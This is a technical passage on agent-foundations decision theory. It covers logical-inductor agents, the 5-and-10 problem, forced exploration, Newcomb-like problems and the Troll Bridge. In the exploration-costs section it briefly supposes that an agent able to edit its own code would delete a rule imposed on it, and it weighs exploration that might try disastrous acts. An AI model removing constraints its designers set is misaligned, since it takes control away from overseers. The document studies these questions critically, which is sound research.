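The counterexample relies on *conditional contracts*, which are bets that are canceled if their condition is false. A trader can build them from ordinary shares. To bet on S given T at the price q = Pₙ(S | T), it buys one share of "S and T" and sells q shares of T. The two trades together cost nothing. If T is false, all the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If T is true, it gains 1 − q when S is true and loses q when S is false.

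Suppose one trader in a logical inductor starts with most of the money. Every day it trades to keep the expected payoff of taking the $5 at about 0.5 and that of taking the $10 at about 0. The agent compares the two and takes the $5.

Each contract pays Uₙ dollars if its condition holds. Suppose that on one day the wealthy trader buys 100 contracts on the $5 at 50 cents each and sells 100 contracts on the $10 at 1 cent each to other traders, whose programs correctly value the $10 at 1.

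| Wealthy trader's contracts | If the agent takes the $5 | If the agent takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 100 on Uₙ given Aₙ = 5, at $0.50 | Pays $50, receives $50 | Market cancels the bet |
| Sells 100 on Uₙ given Aₙ = 10, at $0.01 | Market cancels the bet | Receives $1, pays $100 |
| Net result | $0 | −$99 |

The outcomes in the right-hand column never occur, because the agent takes the $5 every day. The price on the $5 is accurate, so the trader loses nothing there, and the market cancels its absurd bets on the $10. The trader has all its money back the next morning and makes the same bets again. The traders who bet against it on the $10 were right, but they only get their money back too, so they never earn enough to outbid it.

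This assumes that the deductive process has worked out Aₙ and Uₙ by day n + 1. If that takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy on a series of days spaced far enough apart.

The prices satisfy the definition, since nobody exploits this market. They are also consistent with the theorems about self-prediction. The price of "Aₙ = 5" tends to 1, as it should, so the agent predicts its own output very well. The price of "if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" also tends to 1.

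The fault arises because a conditional price is a ratio, and dividing by a tiny price can make a negligible error large enough to change the decision. Suppose the market prices "Aₙ = 10" at 0.001 and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" at 0.00001. PA proves that the two statements are equivalent, so the theorems require the difference between their prices to tend to 0. The difference is already less than 0.001 and can keep shrinking. But the conditional price of Uₙ = 1 given Aₙ = 10 is 0.00001/0.001, or 1%, when it should be 100%.

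Two other theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues don't help here. By the first, the price of a statement that PA doesn't refute stays above 0 in the limit, but PA refutes "Aₙ = 10" for each day n, since it can prove the result of running the agent. By the second, conditioning a logical inductor on a statement, or on an ever-growing list of statements, gives another logical inductor, over the axioms extended by those statements. But the agent conditions on a new false statement each day, and adding these to PA would make it inconsistent. The guarantee is empty for an inconsistent theory.

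The paper anticipated difficulty with questions of this kind. For example, a mathematician can sensibly say that certain elliptic curves would exist if Fermat's last theorem were false, even though strictly anything follows from a falsehood. Garrabrant and colleagues list such answers as something a good reasoner should provide, but leave it unclear whether their inductors do.

The meliorizer also took the $5 and got what it expected, but its belief about the $10 was vacuously true. The logical inductor's price for the $10 is wrong, and no trader ever loses money on the error because the agent never takes the $10.

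### Making the market respect proofs

One reply repairs this example by requiring the market's prices to obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not" exactly, every day, and to give probability 1 to every statement proved so far. From the one line of code in Uₙ, PA has a short proof that if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1. Once this is proved, "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is not 1" has price 0, so "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" has exactly the same price as "Aₙ = 10". Their ratio is then exactly 1, however small the two prices are. The wealthy trader can still push down the price of "Aₙ = 10", but can't lower the expected payoff given that the agent takes the $10. The agent therefore compares 1 with 0.5 and takes the $10.

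The repair works because PA can prove each act's payoff before the agent has to choose. Such problems hardly need a market, since the proof-based agents of the previous section already handle them. Probabilities were meant for problems where the proof is out of reach and the agent must generalise from experience. For example, Uₙ might respond to Aₙ = 10 by starting a computation that returns 1 but takes far longer than day n allows. On day n nothing on the list connects the $10 with a payoff of 1, so the wealthy trader can again hold the expected payoff of taking the $10 at 0. The commenter who described the repair offered it only as an illustration and expected the general problem to need new ideas.

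That commenter was replying to another, who had noted that modal UDT does well without a chicken clause and inferred that the fault lies in the approximation, not the ideal. The inference is fair for problems where proofs settle the payoffs, but it is little help to a designer who has to build the approximation.

One could also object that the example is contrived, because a single trader has most of the money. It shows only that some logical inductors make the agent take the $5, and others may well make it take the $10. The defence is that it is very hard to calculate which traders will be rich at a given time, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to consider the worst case. It is less clear whether failures found this way would also occur in real systems.

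Raising the price of "Aₙ = 10" would not defeat the wealthy trader, because a higher price doesn't make the agent take the $10. A reader proposed that, before each decision, the designer bring in other traders rich enough to keep the price of every act at ε or above, so that the wealthy trader would lose its bets against the $10. But as long as the agent takes the $5, the market cancels every bet conditional on taking the $10. For the wealthy trader to lose money, the agent has to take the $10 on some days whatever the prices are, and exploration is meant to ensure that it does.

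## Exploration: trying every act now and then

An *exploring* agent takes every act with some small probability ε, however bad the act looks. With the same payoff as before, Uₙ = Aₙ/10, the agent is:

```
A_n():
    if P_n(A_n = 5)  < ε:  return 5
    if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε:  return 10
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10):
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The two opening lines work like the chicken rule, except that a low price triggers them instead of a proof. As long as PA is sound, the proof-based agent never triggers its rule, but the exploring agent does trigger its own.

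Suppose ε is 0.01 and the wealthy trader keeps selling 100 contracts a day, at one cent each, on the payoff of the $10. It loses $99 whenever the agent takes the $10, which now happens about one day in a hundred. A trader that starts with a million dollars goes bankrupt after about 10,000 of these losses, or roughly a million days. The traders who valued the $10 correctly collect the money, and the market's expected payoff for the $10 rises to about 1. The agent then compares 1 with 0.5 and takes the $10. From then on it takes the $5 only when it explores.

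### Where the randomness comes from

A deterministic program cannot explore at random, but in his talk *What would I do*, Garrabrant explains that it can get the same effect by predicting its own output and doing the opposite. Once the market has learned that the $10 is better, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the price of "Aₙ = 5" is below ε. This makes "Aₙ = 5" one of the self-referring statements χₙ from the previous section, with p = ε, so its price tends to ε. No efficient trader can predict on which days the price will be just below ε.

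The agent therefore takes the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days, although the proportion of days on which it takes the $5 only has to keep returning as close as we like to ε, not stay there. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the parity of a single very late digit of π settles a whole block. The right price for each statement is 0.5, yet after a billion true statements in a row, 0.5 looks like a terrible estimate. Exploring days could bunch together in the same way, and the agent might take the $5 for a very long stretch. This can't keep happening if a quick calculation can settle how earlier days turned out before the market has to price the next one.

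Garrabrant also describes an agent that never compares payoffs. In his game, going left always wins and going right wins half the time. The agent works out the probability that it went left given that it won, then goes left with that probability. If it starts by going left half the time, two thirds of its wins come from going left. Copying that share raises it to four fifths, then to eight ninths. Copying leaves only two distributions unchanged, always going left and never going left. Exploration rules out the second, so the agent ends up behaving like the one that compares payoffs.

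### What exploring costs

After the talk, Ben Pace asked whether it was awful to need such a rule to have accurate beliefs. Garrabrant agreed that it was, but he had no better way to handle acts the agent never tries.

With the banknotes, the direct cost is small, since at ε = 0.01 the agent earns 0.995 a day on average instead of 1. But the rule applies equally to a slightly worse banknote and a disaster. *Musings on Exploration* lists acts that nobody should try out of curiosity, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards close to the ground, or overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If an agent takes such an act with probability 0.01 at each decision, it has a 37% chance of avoiding the act for 100 decisions, and about one chance in 23,000 of avoiding it for 1,000.

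LIDT can't take this into account, because it scores each day separately and no day's payoff includes the agent's later losses. The post argues that an agent should explore only when it expects to learn something useful for later decisions and doesn't expect the act to do irreversible harm. AIXI, the idealised agent from an earlier section, explores for this sort of reason. The post also predicts that an agent able to edit its own code would delete a rule that forces it to explore. In the comments, one reader answered that the agent would keep the rule if it understood its purpose. Another pointed out that an agent learns mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, since a large enough program can simulate smaller ones facing the same choice. Only a few of these agents would then be harmed. The reply was that the standard version still keeps exploring forever, regardless of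 which agents it learns from.

If AIXI's initial beliefs give a high probability to a world that punishes every departure from some fixed sequence of acts, it follows that sequence forever and never learns that the punishment isn't real. The wealthy trader trapped LIDT in the same way, and forced exploration fixes both problems. So I don't think the post's alternative removes the need for exploration, though it does show why a fixed rate is a crude way to provide it.

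People don't try every act, yet they seem to have a good idea of what the untried ones would lead to. A reader who commented on the talk attributed this to our assumption that the world follows simple rules, which lets us extrapolate from what we have seen. Without that assumption, we couldn't rule out that diving into a sewer brings a reward unless we tried it. An agent that can't assume simple rules has to accept some failures to find out what its acts lead to.

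Exploration also gives little evidence about unattractive acts. The conditional price is the price of "Aₙ = a and Uₙ = u" divided by the price of "Aₙ = a", which is about ε for an unattractive act, so any error in the first price is multiplied by 1/ε. An error of 0.001 shifts the conditional price by 0.1 when ε is 0.01, and by 1 when ε is 0.001. A designer who lowers ε to avoid bad acts therefore gets worse estimates of what those acts would do, at least until the market has run for many more days.

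### Exploring less and less

A designer might let ε fall towards zero, so that the agent loses almost nothing in the long run. But if ε falls too fast, the agent gets too little data. One reader of Garrabrant's talk thought that any ε above zero ought to be enough, because it rules out division by zero, but the agent also needs data.

Suppose the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n. These probabilities add up to 1, so it explores about once in its whole existence, and a wealthy trader can afford the loss. If the probability is 1/n instead, the sum grows without limit, and a trader that bets against the $10 every day eventually goes broke. But the trader can choose to bet only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, which again add up to 1. The agent then gets the decisions on those days wrong, and they may be the important ones.

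Garrabrant points out that other traders can make things worse, because the agent explores only when a price drops below ε. On the chosen days, a helper can buy enough shares in "Aₙ = 10" to hold their price just above that day's ε, so the agent never explores. The helper loses its stake each time, but the stakes are small enough to add up to a finite amount, so nobody exploits the market.

*Density Zero Exploration* describes Garrabrant's solution, which gives a positive weight p(X) to every infinite set X of days that an efficient program can pick out, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of exploring on day n is the sum of p(X)/k over all the sets X that contain day n, where n is the kth day in X. If the powers of 2 have weight 1/1,000, for example, the agent explores on the hundredth power of 2 with probability at least 1/100,000, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the simple 1/n rule.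 The probabilities on each set X add up to infinity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, but the overall rate of exploration still tends to zero. Other sets don't matter, because the traders are efficient programs and can't pick them out.

Proving that the agent explores infinitely often on each set takes some care. The natural proof uses a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores on day n" and profits if exploration stops. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* points out that this trader may have to wait a very long time to learn whether the agent explored. If it keeps selling while it waits, its possible debts grow without limit, and if it stops selling, it earns too little from the shrinking prices. An update to the post withdraws this objection for cases where, on at least some infinite subset, news of each exploration arrives within an easily computable delay.

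Lowering the exploration rate over time deals with losses that last a day. But if an act destroys everything for good, the agent must never take it, and every scheme here works by making sure the agent takes each act infinitely often.

### The same act, taken for a different reason

Even where exploring is harmless, it may measure the wrong thing. The agent can now take the $5 either because it has the higher expected payoff or because the price of "Aₙ = 5" fell below ε. These two cases may take different amounts of time to compute. More importantly, the market can predict the agent's usual choice but not its exploring, so anything that depends on predictions will differ between the two.

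Garrabrant's example keeps the agent exactly as it is and changes the payoff to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1,000.

The agent gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one for being expected to take the $5. This is essentially Newcomb's problem, with the market as the predictor. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, since both use the same prices. (Predictors weaker than the agent raise other problems, which come up later with policies.) With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are:

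| Agent's usual choice | Price of "Aₙ = 5" | Payoff on days it takes the $5 | Payoff on days it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| The $5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |

An agent that mostly takes the $5 usually earns 0.104, more than nine times the 0.011 earned by one that mostly takes the $10. But in each row the $10 pays 0.005 more than the $5, and the agent compares payoffs only within a row.

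Suppose the agent starts out taking the $5. On about one day in a hundred it explores and takes the $10. The market didn't predict this, so the price of "Aₙ = 5" is still 0.99, and the agent earns 0.109. The agent learns that the $10 is better and switches to it. Once the market adjusts, the price drops to 0.01 and the agent's payoff falls to about a tenth of what it was. The agent can't tell from its data that switching was a mistake, because exploring the $5 now earns it 0.006, which is even less.

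A causal decision theorist would say that the agent is right, because on any given day the price is already fixed, and at that price the $10 pays more. But a designer choosing between a program that always returns 5 and one that always returns 10 would choose the first, which earns 0.105 a day against 0.01. The designer is comparing what each output earns when the program returns it every day, and exploring one day at a time never tests that.

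It is perhaps surprising that an agent modelled on EDT takes both boxes, since EDT usually takes one. The tickle defence explains why. The price is the tickle, and because the agent reads it before choosing, its choice carries no further evidence about what the market predicted.

### An opponent that imitates the agent

The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that is about as powerful as the agent and tries to do whatever the agent does. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The opponent cooperates with probability q, which follows its forecast of the agent's action. The expected payoff is then 2q for cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1 for defecting.

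If the agent starts by cooperating, q is about 0.99. When it explores by defecting, the imitator doesn't expect it and usually cooperates, so the agent gets about 2.98 instead of 1.98. The agent learns to defect. The imitator then learns to expect this and defects too, and the agent ends up with about 1.02. As far as the agent can tell, the imitator's change had nothing to do with its own actions.

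The agent would, however, learn to cooperate with an exact copy of itself that reads the same prices. The copy would explore on the same days, so whenever the agent defected, the copy would defect too, and the agent would get a payoff of 1 instead of the 2 it gets from cooperating. Whether the agent cooperates therefore depends on whether the other player can foresee its exploration. This is odd, because an agent that is reliable on all the days when it doesn't explore already gives its opponent all the assurance it needs.

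### Conditioning on the act or on having explored it

Demski compared two inductor-based agents in 2017, and named them after EDT and CDT. Both use a separate statement Sₙ to decide when to explore, where Sₙ is true exactly when its own price is below ε. On days when Sₙ is true, the agent takes whichever act it least expects to take when exploring. With m possible acts, it takes each of them on at least a fraction ε/m of days in the long run. On other days, the agents choose the act with the highest value of:

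- Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a), for LIEDT, which is LIDT as described so far;
- Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ), for LICDT, which looks only at days when the agent took the act by exploring.

LICDT is like a medical trial that assigns patients to a drug at random, so that their own reasons for taking it can't distort the result. LICDT and LIEDT did not differ as hoped. LICDT was supposed to ignore the correlations that lead EDT to take one box, and LIEDT was supposed to take them into account.

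In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent receives 10 times the price of "the agent takes one box", minus 1 if it does take one box. Demski proved that LIEDT learns to take both boxes, because it can read the price and taking one box always lowers its payoff by 1. LICDT also learns to take both. If the predictor instead knows the actual act, even on days when the agent explores, the agent receives 9 for taking one box and 0 for taking both. LIEDT and LICDT then take one box, while an ordinary CDT agent would still take both.

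The blackmail letter from the opening section gives a similar result. In Demski's numbers, a disaster that costs 2 happens on 1% of days, and the blackmailer asks for 1. The letter still comes only when there is a disaster or the agent will pay, but not both. CDT is supposed to refuse, but LICDT goes by what happened on the days it explored. When it got a letter and paid, there was no disaster and it lost 1. When it got a letter and refused, there was a disaster and it lost 2. So after a letter, it pays. An agent that always pays gets a letter on every day without a disaster and loses about 1.01 a day on average, while one that always refuses loses 0.02.

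Demski later noticed that the two agents can refuse after all, for a reason he thought was terrible. Suppose disasters are rarer than ε and the agent explores by the rule at the start of this section, taking any act it considers too unlikely. If it usually paid, nearly every letter would arrive on a day when it was going to pay. On reading a letter, it would then be almost certain that it would pay, so the rule would make it refuse. The agent therefore can't usually pay.

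The same quirk loses the agent money in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem described earlier. The agent sees a full box only on days when it will take that box alone. After enough of these days it becomes nearly certain that it will take only the full box, so the rule makes it take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. From some point on, the agent never sees a full box.

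On most ordinary problems LIEDT and LICDT agree. Once an agent has settled on one act, it takes the others only when it explores, so both agents have the same evidence about those. They can differ only about the usual act, and only if the payoff depends on whether the agent explored. Demski proved that they end up behaving the same way when the payoff depends only on the act and no two acts have the same payoff. He conjectured something similar for a wider class of problems. All this assumes that the environment doesn't react to the exploration itself, which the Troll Bridge problem in the next section is designed to violate.

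### Can the agent explore predictably?

If unpredictable exploration gives the wrong answers, an agent might instead explore on a schedule that others can foresee. *Predictable Exploration* finds two difficulties with this. First, the market could foresee the schedule too. On a day when everyone knows that the agent will take the $10, the price of "Aₙ = 5" is again close to zero, and the conditional price for the $5 is as unreliable as it was without exploration. Second, predictable exploration could teach the agent not to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an opponent who can see that the agent is about to cooperate may defect. It would help in Newcomb's problem, where the agent does better if others know it will take one box.

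The post suggests exploring whole policies instead of single acts. It gives the example of NicerBot, a player that cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. An opponent who wants NicerBot to cooperate therefore has a reason to cooperate too. LIEDT and LICDT still defect against NicerBot, because a single unexpected defection doesn't change NicerBot's estimate in time. The post gets around the first difficulty by using an earlier, weaker stage of the market, a method that belongs with the choice of policies.

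A commenter on the post describes exploration as an attempt to cut every link between the agent's act and whatever might predict it. If something still matches the act after that, the agent treats it as an effect of the act. This explains why both of Demski's agents take one box against a perfect predictor and two against a predictor that is only their equal. The flaw in the method is that it also cuts links the agent should keep. An agent should cut the link to an enemy who is trying to guess where it will hide, but exploration also cuts the link to a partner who will cooperate if he can predict cooperation.

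### Learners that only track rewards

The trouble also arises without logical inductors. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied much simpler agents that have no beliefs about their own code. Such an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each act in each situation, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another.

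Their motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, without other drivers knowing which it has chosen. The trial may well show that careful driving takes little extra time and avoids accidents. But once every such car is careful and people know it, drivers may constantly cut in front of them, an effect the trial did not measure.

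They model this with an environment whose rewards depend on both the agent's act and its policy, here the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the agent takes one box with probability p, one box pays 10p on average and two boxes pay 10p + 5. The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But two boxes pay 5 more at every value of p, just as the $10 always paid 0.005 more in Garrabrant's example.

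Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent's policy converges, it must converge to a *ratifiable* one, in which every act the agent takes has the highest expected reward given that it follows that policy. The proof assumes that, in the limit, the agent takes only the acts with the highest estimates, and that its estimates are correct for the policy it converges to. If some act were better under that policy than one the agent takes, the agent would estimate it to be better and move away from the policy. Standard methods such as Q-learning learn correct estimates in the limit when rewards vary continuously with the policy, provided the agent tries every act infinitely often and reduces its learning rate suitably.

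The only ratifiable policy in this Newcomb's problem is to always take both boxes, which earns 5. An agent that satisfies the conditions therefore can't converge to the best policy.

Exploration drives out one-boxing. Bell and colleagues also consider agents that may stop trying some acts, so their estimates need to be accurate only for the acts they keep taking. Such an agent can settle on any single act, including taking one box. If it settles on one box, it gets the better result because it never finds out that taking both would have paid more on that occasion. That is no basis for a design, since an agent that stops trying some acts could just as well get stuck on the $5 when nobody is predicting it.

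Every environment of this kind with continuous rewards has a ratifiable policy, but the agent may not find one. In *Death in Damascus*, you must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who can predict your policy, goes where he expects you to be. You get 10 if you avoid him and 0 if you don't. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. An agent that always takes the act with the highest estimated reward, apart from a shrinking amount of exploration, never has a fifty-fifty policy, so its policy never converges.

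An inductor-based agent does better here if Death uses the market's price to predict the agent's choice. The agent prefers the city with the lower market probability, so it stays in Damascus roughly when the price of "it stays in Damascus" is below 0.5. By the argument for χₙ, that price tends to 0.5, which makes the agent as unpredictable as it needs to be.

Agents of the simpler kind can also learn to mix if they choose acts in proportion to how good they look and shift towards the best one slowly enough. In many thousands of runs by Bell and colleagues on a lopsided version of the problem, where the best policy is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, the agents reliably reached that policy when the shift was slow. But in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays with the same probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10, the agents kept swinging from one move to another.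 Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the agents never settle.

The theorem doesn't cover learners that estimate the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues mention this approach as a way to avoid the problem, but add that nobody knew how practical it was. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent of this kind, which chooses how often to take one box against a predictor of varying accuracy. The agent found the best policy at every accuracy, even when the predictor was purely random. But it had full information about the rewards, so it didn't have to try other policies to learn what they would bring.

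## The Troll Bridge: a test for agents that use these rules

The chicken rule and forced exploration both make an agent take an act for some reason other than expecting a good payoff. The Troll Bridge is a decision problem that penalizes agents for doing this. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. But if it crosses for a bad reason, a troll under the bridge blows it up and the agent gets −10.

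Sam Eisenstat found the results, and Abram Demski explained them in *Troll Bridge* (2019). Demski thinks Tsvi Benson-Tilsen came up with the troll, but he isn't sure. One kind of agent may be unable to cross for a bad reason that another kind could have, so the troll's trigger has to match the agent. In each version below, the agent uses Löb's theorem to become certain that crossing would blow up the bridge.

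### An agent that acts only on proofs

For an agent that acts on proofs, the bad reason is faulty logic. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that crossing pays 10, and the agent would cross whatever the facts were. So the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent:

```
U():
    if A() is "cross":
        if PA is inconsistent:  return -10
        else:                   return 10
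    else:
        return 0
```

A is the proof-based procedure that gets the $10 in the 5-and-10 problem. For each payoff, from best to worst, it looks first for a proof that crossing yields that payoff, then for a proof that staying does. Let X be the statement "if A crosses, then U = −10". The following argument works in PA.

1. Suppose PA proves X, and suppose A crosses.
2. From the code of U, PA proves that staying pays 0, so A's search never gets as far as −10. Since A crossed, PA must have proved that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
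3. Either statement conflicts with X unless A doesn't cross. So PA proves that A doesn't cross.
4. Then PA also proves "if A crosses, U = 10", because the condition is false. A checks for this proof before anything else and crosses if it exists. PA can verify all this, so PA proves that A crosses.
5. PA has proved that A crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
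6. Lines 1 to 5 show that if PA proves X, then X is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing pays 10 or 0, because lines 3 and 4 would then make it inconsistent, so A stays.

Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that A crosses, and a reader pointed out that the theorem doesn't generally hold under an extra supposition. The argument above avoids this problem by dropping the supposition before applying the theorem.

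Another objection was that the argument depends on what A does if its search finds nothing. Demski replied that one can adjust the troll to match a changed agent. This agent requires no adjustment, since its search always finds the short proof that staying yields 0.

Nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, and if it is, a program that just returns "cross" earns 10. X is true of A only because A doesn't cross, as with the spurious proofs. In the 5-and-10 problem, though, PA could prove that the $10 pays 10, and with the chicken rule, that proof ruled out any false payoff. Here PA can't prove that crossing earns 10, because that depends on PA being consistent. The same difficulty arises in the problem from the chicken section where the $10 pays 0 if PA proves that A leaves it.

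### The result before it had a troll

Eisenstat first used the example against a conjecture about logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a program gave an output that it doesn't give. Garrabrant had suggested that when PA proves two opposite implications about such an output, the one with the much shorter proof is the correct counterfactual. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that gets 5 for act 2. For act 1 it gets 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and it takes act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 gives 10.

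Suppose this agent takes act 1 and doesn't get 0. Then PA is consistent, and the agent found the proof it was searching for. PA can check this, so it proves that the agent takes act 1 and gets 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. PA together with the supposition thus proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So PA refutes the supposition and proves that act 1 pays 0. It has no proof that act 1 pays anything else.

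Limiting the length of proofs doesn't change the outcome. If the agent checks only proofs of up to n symbols, the proof that act 1 pays 0 is about log n symbols long. PA can now also prove that act 1 pays 10, because running the agent shows that it takes act 2, which makes the condition "the agent takes act 1" false. But that proof must be longer than n symbols, or the agent would have found it and taken act 1, so the misleading proof is the shorter one. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a repaired conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

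Eisenstat thinks the fault is in the step from "the agent takes act 1" to "its proof search succeeded". The search causes the act, so this step reasons from an effect back to its cause. The inference is valid, but it isn't how we work out what would happen if the agent took act 1. Causal decision theory avoids this by cutting the causal links into the act, and Eisenstat notes that we have no good equivalent for proofs.

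### An agent that weighs probabilities

Demski objects that the proof-based agent becomes certain that crossing would cause an explosion, when it should be unsure. He doesn't fault it for staying. It can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe, and it has no way to weigh a small risk.

An agent that compares expected payoffs can weigh risks, so we might expect it to cross if it thinks PA is probably consistent. Suppose its probabilities P respect proofs, which means that P gives 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. The agent is:

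```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0:  return "cross"
    if P(stay) = 0:   return "stay"
    return the act with the higher expected payoff, or "stay" if they tie
```

The first two lines are the chicken rule for probabilities, which keeps the agent from dividing by zero when it computes an expected payoff given an act. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first line makes the agent cross. X is again "if A crosses, then U = −10".

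1. Suppose PA proves X, and suppose A crosses.
2. P respects proofs, so if P(cross) is above 0, the expected payoff of crossing is exactly −10. The expected payoff of staying is 0. The last line of the program would therefore choose to stay.
3. Since A crossed, it must have done so because P(cross) = 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
4. So if PA proves X, then X is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X.

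The agent is therefore certain that crossing would yield −10, and it stays. If PA is sound and P assigns probability 0 only to statements that PA refutes, the first line never makes the agent cross. The troll therefore never has a reason to act, and if the agent crossed because crossing looked better, it would get 10.

How bad the explosion is hardly matters. If its utility were −0.000001 instead of −10, the proof would still work, because line 2 requires only that crossing is worth less than staying, which is worth 0. If the agent assigned probability q to the bridge blowing up, crossing would be worth 10(1 − q) − 0.000001q, which is above 0 unless q is more than about 99.99999%. Almost any doubt would therefore make the agent cross, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up.

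This can happen even if the agent thinks there is only one chance in a billion that its logic is unsound. The agent judges crossing by what it expects given that it crosses, and it assigns probability to crossing only in cases where its logic is unsound. Demski compares this with the smoking lesion, in which smoking is bad news about the smoker, and calls the Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". He considers the refusal an outright mistake, because the agent should be able to estimate how likely its logic is to fail and weigh that against the payoff of 10.

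### What if the agent can't see every proof?

Several readers thought real agents would escape this problem because no real agent has probabilities that respect every proof. One argued that an agent with good but uncertain judgement can cross without a proof, since 99% confidence that crossing yields 10 is enough. Demski answered that if the argument for X goes through and the uncertain agent finds it, the agent becomes certain of X and loses its 99% confidence.

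A reader then asked what "PA proves X" means for such an agent. If it means that a proof exists, line 2 fails, because an agent that hasn't found the proof may still expect a good payoff. If it means that the agent's own limited search finds a proof, line 2 holds, but the ordinary form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski pointed to Critch's version of the theorem for limited searches, and granted that extra assumptions are needed because a limited search may not find the right proof. The argument is therefore only an outline for limited agents, though it is complete for ideal ones.

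The argument also needs full certainty. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* passed on Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if we read "provable" as "at least 95% probable". The proof of Löb's theorem uses the fact that if S and "if S, then T" are both provable, so is T. But if S and "if S, then T" each have probability 0.95, T may have a probability of only 0.90. The proof therefore wouldn't apply to an agent that could never be more than 95% sure of anything, even that 1 + 1 = 2.

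### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Demski next considers an agent that explores, which might be expected to cross now and then and discover that the bridge is safe. But he regards exploration as another form of the chicken rule, and arranges the rules in a series:

| The agent takes act a if | What this secures |
|---|---|
| PA proves that it won't take a | PA has a model in which the agent takes a |
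| P(a) = 0 | The expected payoff given a is always defined |
| P(a) is below ε | The agent has some experience of a |
| A random device picks a, with a small probability ε | The agent has some experience of a |

If P gives probability 0 to exactly the statements that PA refutes, then P(a) is 0 exactly when PA proves that the agent won't take a, so the first two rules are the same. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε extends the rule to very unlikely acts. A random device serves the same purpose using external randomness.

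A troll who objects to the chicken rule should therefore also object to exploration. In this version he blows up the bridge if the agent crosses on an exploring round or if PA is inconsistent. The agent plays many rounds and learns from them. On a small fraction of rounds it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. On the others it follows the program above, but breaks ties at random. For any one round, let X be the statement "if I cross on this round, I get −10".

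1. Suppose PA proves X, and suppose the agent crosses on this round.
2. The agent knows that crossing pays −10 and staying pays 0, so it didn't cross because crossing looked better.
3. It was therefore exploring, or it crossed because P(cross) = 0, which happens only if PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge either way.
4. So if PA proves X, then X is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X.

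The agent now crosses only on exploring rounds when the coin sends it across, and the troll blows up the bridge on each of those crossings. Exploration was supposed to correct false beliefs about acts that the agent avoids, but here every crossing confirms the agent's belief. Although the troll now sometimes acts, an agent that crossed by choice would still get 10 each time.

### Logical inductors at the bridge

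Unlike a logical inductor, the exploring agent above has probabilities that respect proofs from the start. Demski first sketched the argument for inductors in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). There, the agent uses an early stage of the market to choose a whole policy, and the troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores. Suppose that by day n the market has processed a proof that crossing on day n ends in an explosion. If n is large enough, the prices should reflect the proof, so the agent will cross only if it is exploring, and the troll will blow up the bridge. So for large n, a proof that crossing ends in an explosion implies that it does, and Löb's theorem then gives such a proof. Demski wrote that he had not checked the sketch in detail.

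*Troll Bridge* makes the same claim about LIDT with exploration, without proving it. The agent may start with good beliefs, cross for a long time, collect 10 on almost every round and apparently learn that crossing is safe. It may then find the proof against crossing and refuse to cross from then on. If the claim is right, a long record of success does not assure the designer that the agent will keep crossing.

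Paul Christiano doubted the 2017 sketch and suggested a test case in which one trader starts with 90% of the money and tries to make the agent cross. Demski replied that the answer depends on how the market handles proofs. If a statement's price jumps to 1 as soon as its proof appears, the rich trader is eliminated at once and the argument works. If the price only moves quickly towards 1, the argument might fail.

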